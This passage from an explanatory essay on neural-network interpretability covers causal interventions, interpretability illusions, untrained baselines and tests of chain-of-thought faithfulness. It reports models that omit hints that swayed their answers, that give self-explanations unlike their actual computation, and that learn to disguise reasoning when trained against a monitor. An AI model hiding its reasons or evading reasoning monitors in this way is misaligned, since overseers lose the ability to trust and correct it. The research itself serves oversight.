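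In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published at the same time, Lindsey and colleagues used the method on the chat model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas and then to "Austin", with another path directly from Dallas to "Austin". To check the middle step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and put in California features from another prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that an internal representation of Texas helped to produce the original answer, since a model that had only memorised "Dallas" and "Austin" together would not respond this way. Another graph covers addition, which the model does differently from the method given in its own explanation.

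The interventions also have limits. To suppress a feature, the researchers often set it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which may not occur in ordinary use. They also said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published were successes. A similar graph may therefore not exist for a given output.

In the mango sentence, GPT-2 small chooses between "Juana" and "Kristi" mainly by attending to one of them, so an attribution graph that treats attention patterns as fixed would leave out the step we most want to explain. Anthropic researchers addressed this in July 2025 with a method that traces why an attention head attends to a word, by finding which pairs of features draw its attention there. A library for making attribution graphs of open models had become public in May 2025, so researchers outside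 the company could try making their own.

Barez and colleagues treat the use of replacement models to search for circuits as a distinct group of methods. They also survey ways to train networks that are easier to understand. One is to make most of the weights zero, so that each part has few connections. This reduces the need for a replacement model, but it doesn't help explain a model that already exists.

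### Unfamiliar states and dormant pathways

All these tests change a network's internal state, possibly to one the network never enters by itself. The results may therefore show how the network responds to tampering rather than why it gave its answer. Geiger and colleagues note that interchange interventions use only values that occur on actual inputs. This helps, but combining one value from the source input with the rest from the base input may still produce a new state. Unfamiliar states do not always cause trouble, since Othello-GPT made sensible moves even when researchers gave it boards that no game could produce.

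Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a more specific danger. A patch along a direction may work by waking a pathway that the network does not otherwise use. Their simplest example is a network that outputs whatever number *x* it receives. Its three neurons hold *x*, 0 and *x*, and it computes the output as

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third.

The first neuron has no effect on the output, the second is always 0, and the third appears to determine the output alone. Suppose the base input is 3 and the source input is 7. If we copy the third neuron's value from the source, the output changes to 7, as it should. If we instead patch along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, the neurons change from 3, 0, 3 to 5, 2, 3, and the output is 2 × 2 + 3, which is also 7. This patch uses the difference between the two inputs in the first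 neuron, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second, which is normally 0.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction in layer 8's MLP step that encodes which friend's name comes first. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution to the task from this step. Patching along the resulting direction reduced the preference for the receiver's name by 46.7%. But part of this direction has no route to the output. After they removed that part, the patch reduced the preference by only 13.5%, and patching the entire MLP step increased it by 8%. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the step's weights with random ones.

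They then searched the network's main stream of activations after layer 8, to which every earlier layer adds its results. The direction they found there reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the network usually switched to the giver's name. When they removed the part of the direction that the main copying heads can't read, the reduction was still 127.5%. Patching the whole stream reduced the preference by 123.6%. The direction also separated sentences by the order of the names, and the steering heads write to it. This evidence makes the direction convincing, although the same method had found a misleading one elsewhere in the network.

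The problem also affects factual recall. In a larger version of GPT-2, the researchers found directions that, when patched, made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect vanished when they removed the part of each direction with no route to the output, so such a patch doesn't show that the model stores the tower's location at that point.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that some intuitive and desirable explanations would also be illusions under this definition, so the test may reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but credit the examples with moving the field forward.

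The small network supports the first objection. Its supposedly illusory direction carries *x*/√2 and affects the output with a weight of √2, so it contributes exactly *x*. If we use it as one axis and choose (1, −1, 0)/√2 and the third neuron as the others, those two contribute −*x* and *x*, which cancel out, so the "illusory" direction accounts for the whole output. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in this network. They reply that redescribing GPT-2 small in this way would require mixing activations from different components, and that we cannot choose what those components are.

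That answer is convincing for the layer 8 result, where both the earlier circuit and the patch of the whole MLP step also suggest that the step contributes little. It is less convincing as a general rule, because a component may contain two states that both matter but normally cancel out, and patching the whole component would then show no effect either. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely to happen in as many layers as their results would require. A researcher who suspects it in a particular case could look for inputs on which the two states don't cancel out, since the network would use them on those inputs without any patch.

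## Ruling out rival explanations and chance results

When an explanation passes an intervention test, rival explanations might pass it too. The test may also be so easy that even a network with random weights would pass. A high score doesn't reveal either problem, so we have to check for both separately.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could in principle single out its value. Suppose we know that *y* = (*a* + *b*)*x*, and *y* is always 10 times *x*. Then *a* + *b* is 10, but *a* and *b* could be 3 and 7 or 4 and 6, and we can't find out which by measuring *x* and *y* again. We need either a different kind of measurement or a stricter assumption, such as *b* = 0. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence and meets the chosen standard.

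### Every explanation of a tiny network

We usually can't check every rival to an explanation. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so someone could propose more than 10⁴³ different sets of heads as a circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network small enough that they could check every candidate. The network learned XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

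They first tested every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in 535.8 ways. That makes about 45,500 explanations of one tiny network, all perfect by the standard used. They also worked in the opposite direction, from two candidate algorithms, and searched for places in the network where the algorithms' variables could lie. They found 159 mappings that passed every interchange intervention and included no unnecessary neurons.

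A small example shows how one circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose a network approves a joint loan if *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ is more than 0.5, where

*h*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1).

| Applicants with jobs | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | Refuse |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 | Approve |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | Refuse |

We can interpret *h*₁ as "at least one has a job" and *h*₂ as "both have jobs", so that the network approves if the first is true and the second is false. We could equally treat 0 as "true" and read *h*₁ as "neither has a job". These two descriptions differ only in notation, so we don't need to choose between them. We could also interpret *h*₁ as the number of applicants with jobs. This is a stronger claim, because it implies that another part of the network could compute from *h*₁ whether the couple has two incomes.

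Some of the interpretations in the XOR study may differ only in notation, so the total probably exceeds the number of real disagreements. The 85 circuits are harder to dismiss because they consist of different parts. More than one of them could be active at once, as with the copying heads and their backups in GPT-2 small. But a circuit that computes XOR after an experimenter has silenced the rest of the network may contribute very little when the whole network is running.

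The number of valid explanations grew with the size of the network and fell when the network had to learn several tasks, perhaps because it had fewer parts to spare. Language models are much larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so we can't predict from this study how many rivals an explanation of GPT-2 small has. A further check on a network for handwritten digits suggests that the problem isn't limited to logic gates.

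### Any network, any algorithm

Distributed alignment search lets an experimenter rotate a layer's activations before looking for an algorithm's variables. The definition of causal abstraction would allow far more complicated alignment maps than rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we put no limit on the map, we can match any network perfectly to any algorithm for its task. They make five assumptions:

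- The possible inputs are countable, which means that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs lead to different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, there is some activation vector that would make the later layers give any output we choose.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
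- The network does the task correctly on every input.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, but they cite evidence that it usually holds in practice. GPT-2 small doesn't always answer correctly, but we could apply the theorem to only the mango sentences where it does.

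The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. We first number the inputs. Since each input has its own activations, the map can translate the activations for input 17 into a list in which every entry is 17. Any single entry then identifies the input. If we assign the first entry to the variable "who gives", we can always recover the giver by looking up the sentence with that number.

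Suppose Kristi gives the mango in sentence 1 and Juana gives it in sentence 2. We run the network on sentence 1 and copy in the first entry from sentence 2, which changes the list from 1, 1, 1 to 2, 1, 1. The algorithm predicts that the answer will change to "Kristi". No ordinary sentence produces the list 2, 1, 1, so we can translate it back into activations that make the later layers output "Kristi", which exist by the third assumption. Very small changes to these activations don't affect the output, so there are enough of them for every list to have its own. If we do this for every swap, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%.

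This map already contains the algorithm's answers, and it uses the network only as a machine that can output either name. We could construct an equally perfect map for any algorithm that gives the right answers, even one that uses the repeated name or has an absurd intermediate step. If such maps counted, the representability requirement would be useless, because any network that can do a task would represent anything that appears in any algorithm for the task.

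### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows that these maps exist, but not that anyone could find them, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn maps from examples. They compared maps that use whole neurons, linear maps such as rotations, and non-linear maps, which were reversible neural networks with up to ten layers.

In the first task, the network sees two pairs of objects and should answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one matches. As in earlier research, linear maps had much lower IIA in the third layer than in the first. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. A researcher's conclusion about where the network makes its comparisons would therefore depend on the kind of map she allowed. With the most complex map, IIA was over 80% even for a network with random weights, which had not learned the task.

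For one algorithm, which stores the first object and computes the answer from it, IIA stayed around 50% with every map. The researchers suspect that their non-linear maps were too small for this algorithm, since the network's activations do seem to preserve the first object.

They then turned to language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights, and to the task that includes the mango sentence. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the last clause begins with the first-named or the second-named friend. The algorithm then answers with the other name. (This variable doesn't distinguish the giver explanation from the repetition explanation.)

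Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned the task. But with a non-linear map, the algorithm matched the untrained versions of all the models perfectly. The two smaller models had lower scores after training than before. An untrained model can't name the receiver, so the algorithm can't explain its behaviour. But its activations still contain the sentence in scrambled form, and a flexible enough map can apparently learn to unscramble it and find the answer.

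The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map had almost perfect IIA at every stage, including before training, while the IIA of a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but can't justify it formally. The linear map's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the map may also have learned part of the task.

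They also note that their theorem does not guarantee that anyone can learn the map from a limited number of examples, or that the map will work on new inputs. They regard the map in the proof as an extreme case of overfitting. The maps they learned did work on new sentences, but when they tested a map on sentences in which all the names were new, IIA was low. A map that had captured how a model handles names in general should have passed that test.

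Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss states that a network encodes in another way. For example, Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to repeat sequences, and the networks stored each symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as a magnitude. Allowing any map, however, lets researchers find whatever they look for. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled point between these extremes and recommend deciding case by case.

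### Which maps should count

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem since the 1980s. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) objected that, on a loose definition of computation, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. Searle gave the example of the wall behind him running a word processor. Chalmers replied that the object must also divide into parts whose causal relations match those of the computation. Geiger and colleagues consider the new theorem a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's objection, because it holds even for definitions that include such causal conditions.

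They still allow complicated maps in the definition. Even with a contrived map, an experimenter would know exactly how to change a network so that it behaves as the algorithm predicts, and they accept that this is enough for the network to implement the algorithm. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. Besides understanding the outputs we have already seen, we almost always want to know what the system will do with new inputs or after further training, and a contrived map doesn't help with that.

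They illustrate this with a child who can do the task with four objects when one pair is shapes and the other is faces. If she does it by judging each pair and comparing the results, she should also manage when the faces are replaced with arrows that point up or down. If she can't, we would conclude that she had no general representation of sameness, only something that worked for shapes and faces. In the same way, a map should translate the states that the network uses for new inputs. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, in which finding an algorithm's variables with linear maps helped to predict how models would handle altered versions of a task. For example, an altered version might give a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

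This is a good answer to the question of which maps explain something, and the low IIA on new names supports it. Two of their other points are weaker. The first is that Sutter and colleagues found the required maps strikingly difficult to learn, but this was true only of the algorithm that stores the first object. The maps for the other algorithms, including the one for the mango sentence, had high or nearly perfect IIA, so we can't rely on bad maps being hard to find. The second is that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that uses a non-linear representation of a causal variable, but researchers have mostly looked with linear methods, which could not have found one.

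Geiger and colleagues also give a reason not to choose between rival explanations by accuracy alone. Suppose a network wrongly treats one pair of different objects as the same. A variable that means "same" will then fit the network slightly worse than one that means "same, or this particular pair". But under the second variable, the network has made no mistake, because the error has become part of what its internal state represents. The first variable lets us say that the network misjudged the pair, which may explain why its output was wrong. A representation has to be capable of error, so the simpler explanation can be better even though it fits less well.

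### Dead salmon and untrained baselines

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should treat explanations of AI systems as claims of statistical and causal inference. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Analyses that were standard at the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions.

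The salmon's apparent emotions came from testing many places at once, and searching a network can produce false results in the same way. The mango sentence has 14 words and GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so there are 168 places to look for a state that marks the giver. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, we should expect about eight false alarms even if no such state exists. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by 168 and accept only results that would occur by chance less than 0.03% of the time.

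According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Correcting for the number of tests was enough to remove the false result in the salmon study, but the paper argues that interpretability has a deeper problem, because for many common questions more than one explanation fits the record of a network's computation. Collecting more records of the same kind won't solve this lack of identifiability, which also arose in the XOR study.

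*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of trained and untrained transformers of many sizes. In many settings, the autoencoders reconstructed both kinds of activations about equally well, and the automatically written labels for their features had similar scores. One likely reason is that an untrained network's activations still carry information about which word it received. A feature may then respond only to the word "mango", and the label "the word 'mango'" will be accurate and score highly even though the network has learned nothing. A high average label score is therefore not enough to show that the features are meaningful, though these results don't show that features in trained networks are meaningless.

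The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The recorded activations and outputs are the data, and the interpretability method estimates an explanation from them. As with any estimate, we can then ask how much the explanation would change if we used different sentences or started the search from a different random point, whether it fits the data better than specific alternatives, and whether the data could have distinguished between them.

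A network with random weights provides one such alternative, the hypothesis that the method would have given the same result without any training. Suppose we fit several alignment maps to a trained network and to 19 untrained copies, with these results:

| Alignment map | IIA, trained network | Highest IIA, untrained copies |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| One-layer non-linear map | 0.97 | 0.74 |
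| Eight-layer non-linear map | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Although the eight-layer map has the best score, it provides no evidence about what the network learned. The rotation has the lowest score but the largest gap. If training made no difference, the trained network would have a 1 in 20 chance of coming first among the 20, so we can be fairly confident that the rotation found something that training produced.

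We also have to decide how to randomise the weights. Keeping the trained codes for individual words and randomising only the later layers makes the comparison harder, because more information about the words may survive. But even the hardest comparison can't show whether the giver explanation or the repetition explanation is right, since training could have produced either mechanism.

### Prediction and control, or the actual reason

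*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses the pragmatic position that an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict or change the system's behaviour. On this view, several explanations of the same output can be acceptable, so it may seem unnecessary to look for a single correct one. The paper also considers stricter criteria for people who still want a unique explanation.

The pragmatic position suits many purposes. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it works. Similarly, a company that wants its model to stop recommending a withdrawn drug needs a change that works without bad side effects. If two explanations lead to such a change, the company doesn't need to find out which is right.

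Suppose a job applicant asks why a model rejected her. One explanation is that she has a gap in her employment, and another is that she is a mother. If nearly everyone in the company's test data with an employment gap is a mother, the two explanations will predict the model's decisions almost equally well. But a court may treat the two reasons very differently, and the applicant would want to know which one the model acted on.

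Pragmatists can reasonably reply that we should test more cases. The model's scores for people who spent the gap in military service, or for mothers without a gap, would help distinguish between the explanations. Much of the disagreement disappears once we demand accurate predictions over a wide enough range of inputs, and we don't need a special theory of truth to justify that demand.

But prediction and control can't settle every question about a model's reasons. Two mechanisms may give the same outputs for all inputs, like the running total and the shortcut for adding the numbers from 1 to *n*. And with the lookup table from the proof, we could control GPT-2 small's answers perfectly through a variable called "who gives", even if the network never used that information. This would show that the network can output either name once someone puts it into a suitable state, but not what produced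 "Juana" when nobody intervened, which is its motivating reason.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that each network has a single ideal explanation is too strict if it means a single description. Two descriptions that differ only in which value they call "true" can both be correct. A network may also have two mechanisms that both contribute to an answer, just as a person may take an umbrella because it is raining and because she has promised to lend it to someone. The right explanation then names both. Still, explanations that attribute different reasons should not both count as correct merely because they have the same score.

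### Comparing an explanation with its rivals

We can guard against most of these mistakes by making some decisions before seeing the results. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, recommends that researchers register a prediction before generating the test data, then test it blind on networks they have not studied. Next, they should intervene on the supposed mechanism, with proper controls, and check whether larger changes to it have larger effects. Finally, they should test whether the claim holds for inputs unlike the original ones.

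For the mango sentence, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. Name the rivals and say where their predictions differ. Besides the giver and the repeated name, the network might use the name just before "gave". To separate all three, the test sentences should include some in which Rosa gives the mango to one of two friends, some in which both friends' names occur twice, and some such as "The mango came from Kristi, who had picked it for".
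2. Fix the alignment map's complexity, and the layers and words to search. For example, we might allow only rotations, with one dimension per variable, at the last word of layers 7 to 9. If we later try a more complicated map, we should report both results.
3. Run the same search on untrained networks, with the same maps, the same number of attempts and the same training sentences. The score that matters is how far the trained network exceeds them.
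4. Test the map on new names, new verbs and new sentence patterns, without adjusting it. New sentences with the old names are not enough, since the maps that matched untrained models passed that test.
5. Fit each rival as carefully as the favoured explanation. Otherwise the favourite may win only because we spent more time on it.
6. Report which rivals remain.

The texts in which both friends' names appear twice provide some of this evidence for GPT-2 small. A fair report would be: "The network relied mainly on the repeated name. It may also have used the name before 'gave' or some information about who was giving, but our tests do not distinguish between these two possibilities."

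## Testing the explanations a model gives of itself

If we ask a current chat model why it completed the mango sentence with "Juana", it may reply that Kristi was the giver and that people don't give things to themselves. The same model can probably identify who gave what to whom in a new story, so it can represent giving in some sense, and its explanation passes the weakest version of the representability requirement. But this doesn't show that any state marked Kristi as the giver when the model chose "Juana", or that the choice depended on such a state. The model needs the idea of a giver to write its explanation, and that idea may have become active only after we asked.

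An explanation's role depends on when the model writes it. A chain of thought comes before the answer and is part of the model's input while it writes the answer, so it can be one of the answer's causes. An explanation written afterwards can't have caused the answer and can only report, correctly or incorrectly, what did.

### Editing the written steps

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought. It judged that 21.7% of them relied on the text as an account of the model's internal computation. Barez and colleagues think this is often a mistake, and they set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought:

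- causal relevance: each step makes a difference to the answer
- causal dependence: the answer depends on the steps and not on some other factor
- completeness: the text mentions everything that mattered critically
- soundness: the reasoning is correct by ordinary standards.

The last condition is odd because a faithful account of bad reasoning has to include that reasoning. Barez and colleagues concede this but call the four conditions jointly necessary.

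We can test the first two conditions by editing the text. Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is 13 cm and answers 30 cm. If we change the 13 to 14 and let the model continue from there, an answer of 31 suggests that it used the written number. If it still answers 30, it must have got the third side in some other way. In tests of this kind in 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and the effect on the answers varied widely between tasks.

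Models sometimes correct their own errors without saying so in their written reasoning. In a case like one that Barez and colleagues describe, a model writes that the third side of a triangle is 16 cm, then uses 13 cm to calculate the perimeter. Its written steps would give 33 cm instead of the 30 cm it reaches. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts a finding from the same year that a model can continue writing out reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its written reasoning from whether an error in that reasoning affects what it writes next. A model could answer an easy question without its reasoning and still follow an error inserted into it.

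### The hint test

Editing the text can't reveal a cause that the text leaves out. The hint test looks for such causes by introducing one on purpose:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. If the model switches to C, read its reasoning to see whether it admits that the hint played a part.
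4. Repeat this for many questions, and calculate the share of switches in which the model admitted it.

Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. They arranged the options in the examples preceding each question so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position for the new question. When that option was wrong, the models wrote detailed arguments for it, and according to Barez and colleagues they never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the result as evidence against a simple picture in which the question affects the chain of thought and only the chain of thought affects the answer. If that picture were right, similar chains of thought should lead to similar answers, with or without the pattern.

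In 2025 Anthropic tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported this in its chain of thought about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) notes that the unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so the models were not leaving out the hint to save space. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more often but mentioned them in under 2% of cases.

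Young then ran the test on 12 models whose weights are public. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each text depended openly on the hint. By its judgement, the models admitted the hint in 69.7% of cases, from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. The number of weights active in a model made little difference. A second method searched for telltale words first and asked three other models about the unclear cases. For five of the hints, the two methods gave these results:

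| What the hint claims | Admitted, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Admitted, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

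The gap for the professor hint is probably due to texts that mention the professor but then present the case for C as independent of the hint. A word search counts them as admissions, but a judge who asks whether the reasoning depended on the professor may not. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed in the meantime and that his judge was more generous. A statement such as "this model is 75% faithful" therefore means little without a description of the hints and the judge.

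Most users see only the final answer, where admissions are rarer. A word search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young reads the gap as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised, but answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning, so a model may leave the hint out without trying to hide it. Either way, the user gets an explanation that lacks the factor that changed the answer.

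### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A transformer does many things in parallel, so any step-by-step description of its computation has to leave most of it out. The three small models they tested failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed the answer. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced the explanations that left out the hint with three dots, one model's answer changed in roughly 20% to 40% of cases with the professor hint, so in those cases the explanation had helped to produce the answer.

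A model's written reasoning can influence its answer and still mislead the reader. If the prompt hints that the answer is C, the hint may cause the model to write a one-sided argument for C, and that argument may then cause it to answer C. The argument is part of the explanation for the answer, but the reader doesn't learn that the hint made it one-sided.

They also let the models write many answers to each question, and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 texts would mention the hint. With the professor hint, it was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. With two other kinds of hint, extra attempts hardly helped. Zaman and Srivastava regard the rise for the professor hint as a sign that the single texts were incomplete, not unfaithful. But suppose each text has a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, independently of the others. The chance that at least one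 of 16 will do so is

1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89.

We would get this result even if the other 87% of the texts were misleading. The result shows that the model can state the hint, but a user normally gets only one of the texts.

The objection still holds for minor influences, since no readable explanation could list them all. It is much weaker for a hint that changed the answer from B to C, because anyone who asks why the model chose C will want to know about the hint.

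### Tasks that need written reasoning

Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that written reasoning is more reliable when the model can't do the task without it. The text may be a rationalisation if the model can choose its answer in a single pass through the network, but otherwise the model has to write down intermediate results, which people can read. It may need to do this to follow a ball through 100 swaps among five cups. A model doesn't need to write anything before completing the mango sentence, so this argument gives us no reason to trust what it writes about givers.

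Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested the idea on eleven models from six families. They compared a simple hint, a tag containing a wrong answer, with complex hints that the model had to decode. One complex hint gave the answer as (X + D) mod 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so their sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and points to C. Because a model may pick the same answer without a hint, they subtracted the rate at which it did so from the rate at which it followed the hint without admitting it.

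For the simple hint, the difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points, with GPT-5.5 the highest. For complex hints, it was close to zero in most models and reached 17 points in one model, which was tested with a different kind of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still often followed the complex hints, but it almost always showed its working.

These results fit the argument, although the experiment doesn't show whether a model ignored a complex hint because it couldn't decode the hint silently or because writing out the calculation made it less likely to cheat. Which tasks need written reasoning also depends on the model. Most of the models needed it to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 gained at most 12 points of accuracy from it. We should expect fewer tasks to need it as models improve. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that some reasoning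 stays out of the text even in models that nobody has trained to hide it.

Dhoot and colleagues also found that models often wrote out a calculation they could have done silently. This helps anyone who reads chains of thought today, but training can change it. They cite a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, which found that a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning may learn to disguise the reasoning while continuing the behaviour.

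METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reached an even more favourable result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave three models mathematics problems they had always failed, along with clues to the answers, so a correct answer showed that the model had used the clue. One clue gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. Among 21,272 runs with clues too complex to use without writing out the steps, METR found only three in which the model plausibly hid both its working and its use of the clue.

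This result rests on a relaxed standard, which a text can meet by showing every major step of the calculation. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". METR would accept a text in which the model says it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 to get 23. The text shows all the arithmetic, but the model made up the dream and actually answered 23 because of the clue. Under a strict standard, which requires the model to admit that it used a clue, the models were unreliable even with complex clues.

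The relaxed standard makes sense for METR's purpose, which is to detect unwanted behaviour. A chain of thought is monitorable if it allows this kind of detection, which is easier to achieve than faithfulness. A second model that read only the problem, the reasoning and the answer detected 99.3% of the runs with clues and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. However, METR had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues, which may have made them more open about doing so. The results held up under modest attempts to make the models less open.

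Monitorability can also get worse from one model to the next. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of its model GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable. Anyone who relies on written reasoning therefore has to test each new model.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

Hint tests depend on hints swaying a model's answers, which happens less often with newer models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. If a model diagnoses a patient with heart disease and gives her age as the main factor, a reader should expect it to be less likely to diagnose heart disease in a younger patient with the same symptoms.

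In their experiment, one model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a similar question, and predicts how the first model will answer it. The predictor does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

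For example, if the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, it gains 9 of a possible 30 points, so the score is 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, with five predictors. The 7,000 pairs of questions covered subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. For most subjects, they took both questions in a pair from real records that differed in at most two features, because invented changes can produce medically implausible patients. On average, every model's explanations made the predictors more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

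But between about 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which makes it hard to believe that the principle was the reason for its first choice.

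An explanation can be helpful without containing any information about the model's internal workings. To test whether models' explanations of themselves do contain such information, Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The predictors did slightly worse with the replacements. For the GPT-5 models, for example, the score fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. They conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, because a model's own explanations were more helpful in every family, and even when the other model was stronger.

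By the same numbers, an outsider's explanation was nearly as useful as the model's own. The remaining advantage also has a simpler possible cause, which is that a model's explanation may reflect its general tendencies without reporting what happened in this case. For example, a doctor who believes that age matters a great deal will tend to mention it when she explains a diagnosis, even if it made no difference to that diagnosis, and it will tend to influence her next one.

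An explanation's predictive value is thus evidence of behavioural faithfulness over the questions tested, but explanatory faithfulness also requires its steps to match the model's. The explanation "It avoids naming the giver" would help an observer predict GPT-2 small's answers to ordinary mango sentences, even though the network relies mainly on the repeated name. To find out whether a model used the reason it gives, we have to compare its report with its internal states.

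### How Claude said it added 36 and 59

In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues made such a comparison for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. Their attribution graph for this answer contained two main paths. One used rough sizes, such as a number near 36 plus a number near 60, to estimate the sum at about 92. The other used only the last digits, apparently through a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, then 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

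The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is the standard school method, but the graph showed no step in which the model carried a 1. The researchers suggested that models learn to explain sums from people's written explanations, but have to learn for themselves how to produce the answers.

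Claude described carrying correctly, so it could represent carrying well enough to write about it. The explanation fails because Claude doesn't seem to have used that representation to compute the original sum. The evidence comes from one graph, which simplifies the model, though the experiments on Llama3-8B's arithmetic also found a collection of partial rules and no carrying.

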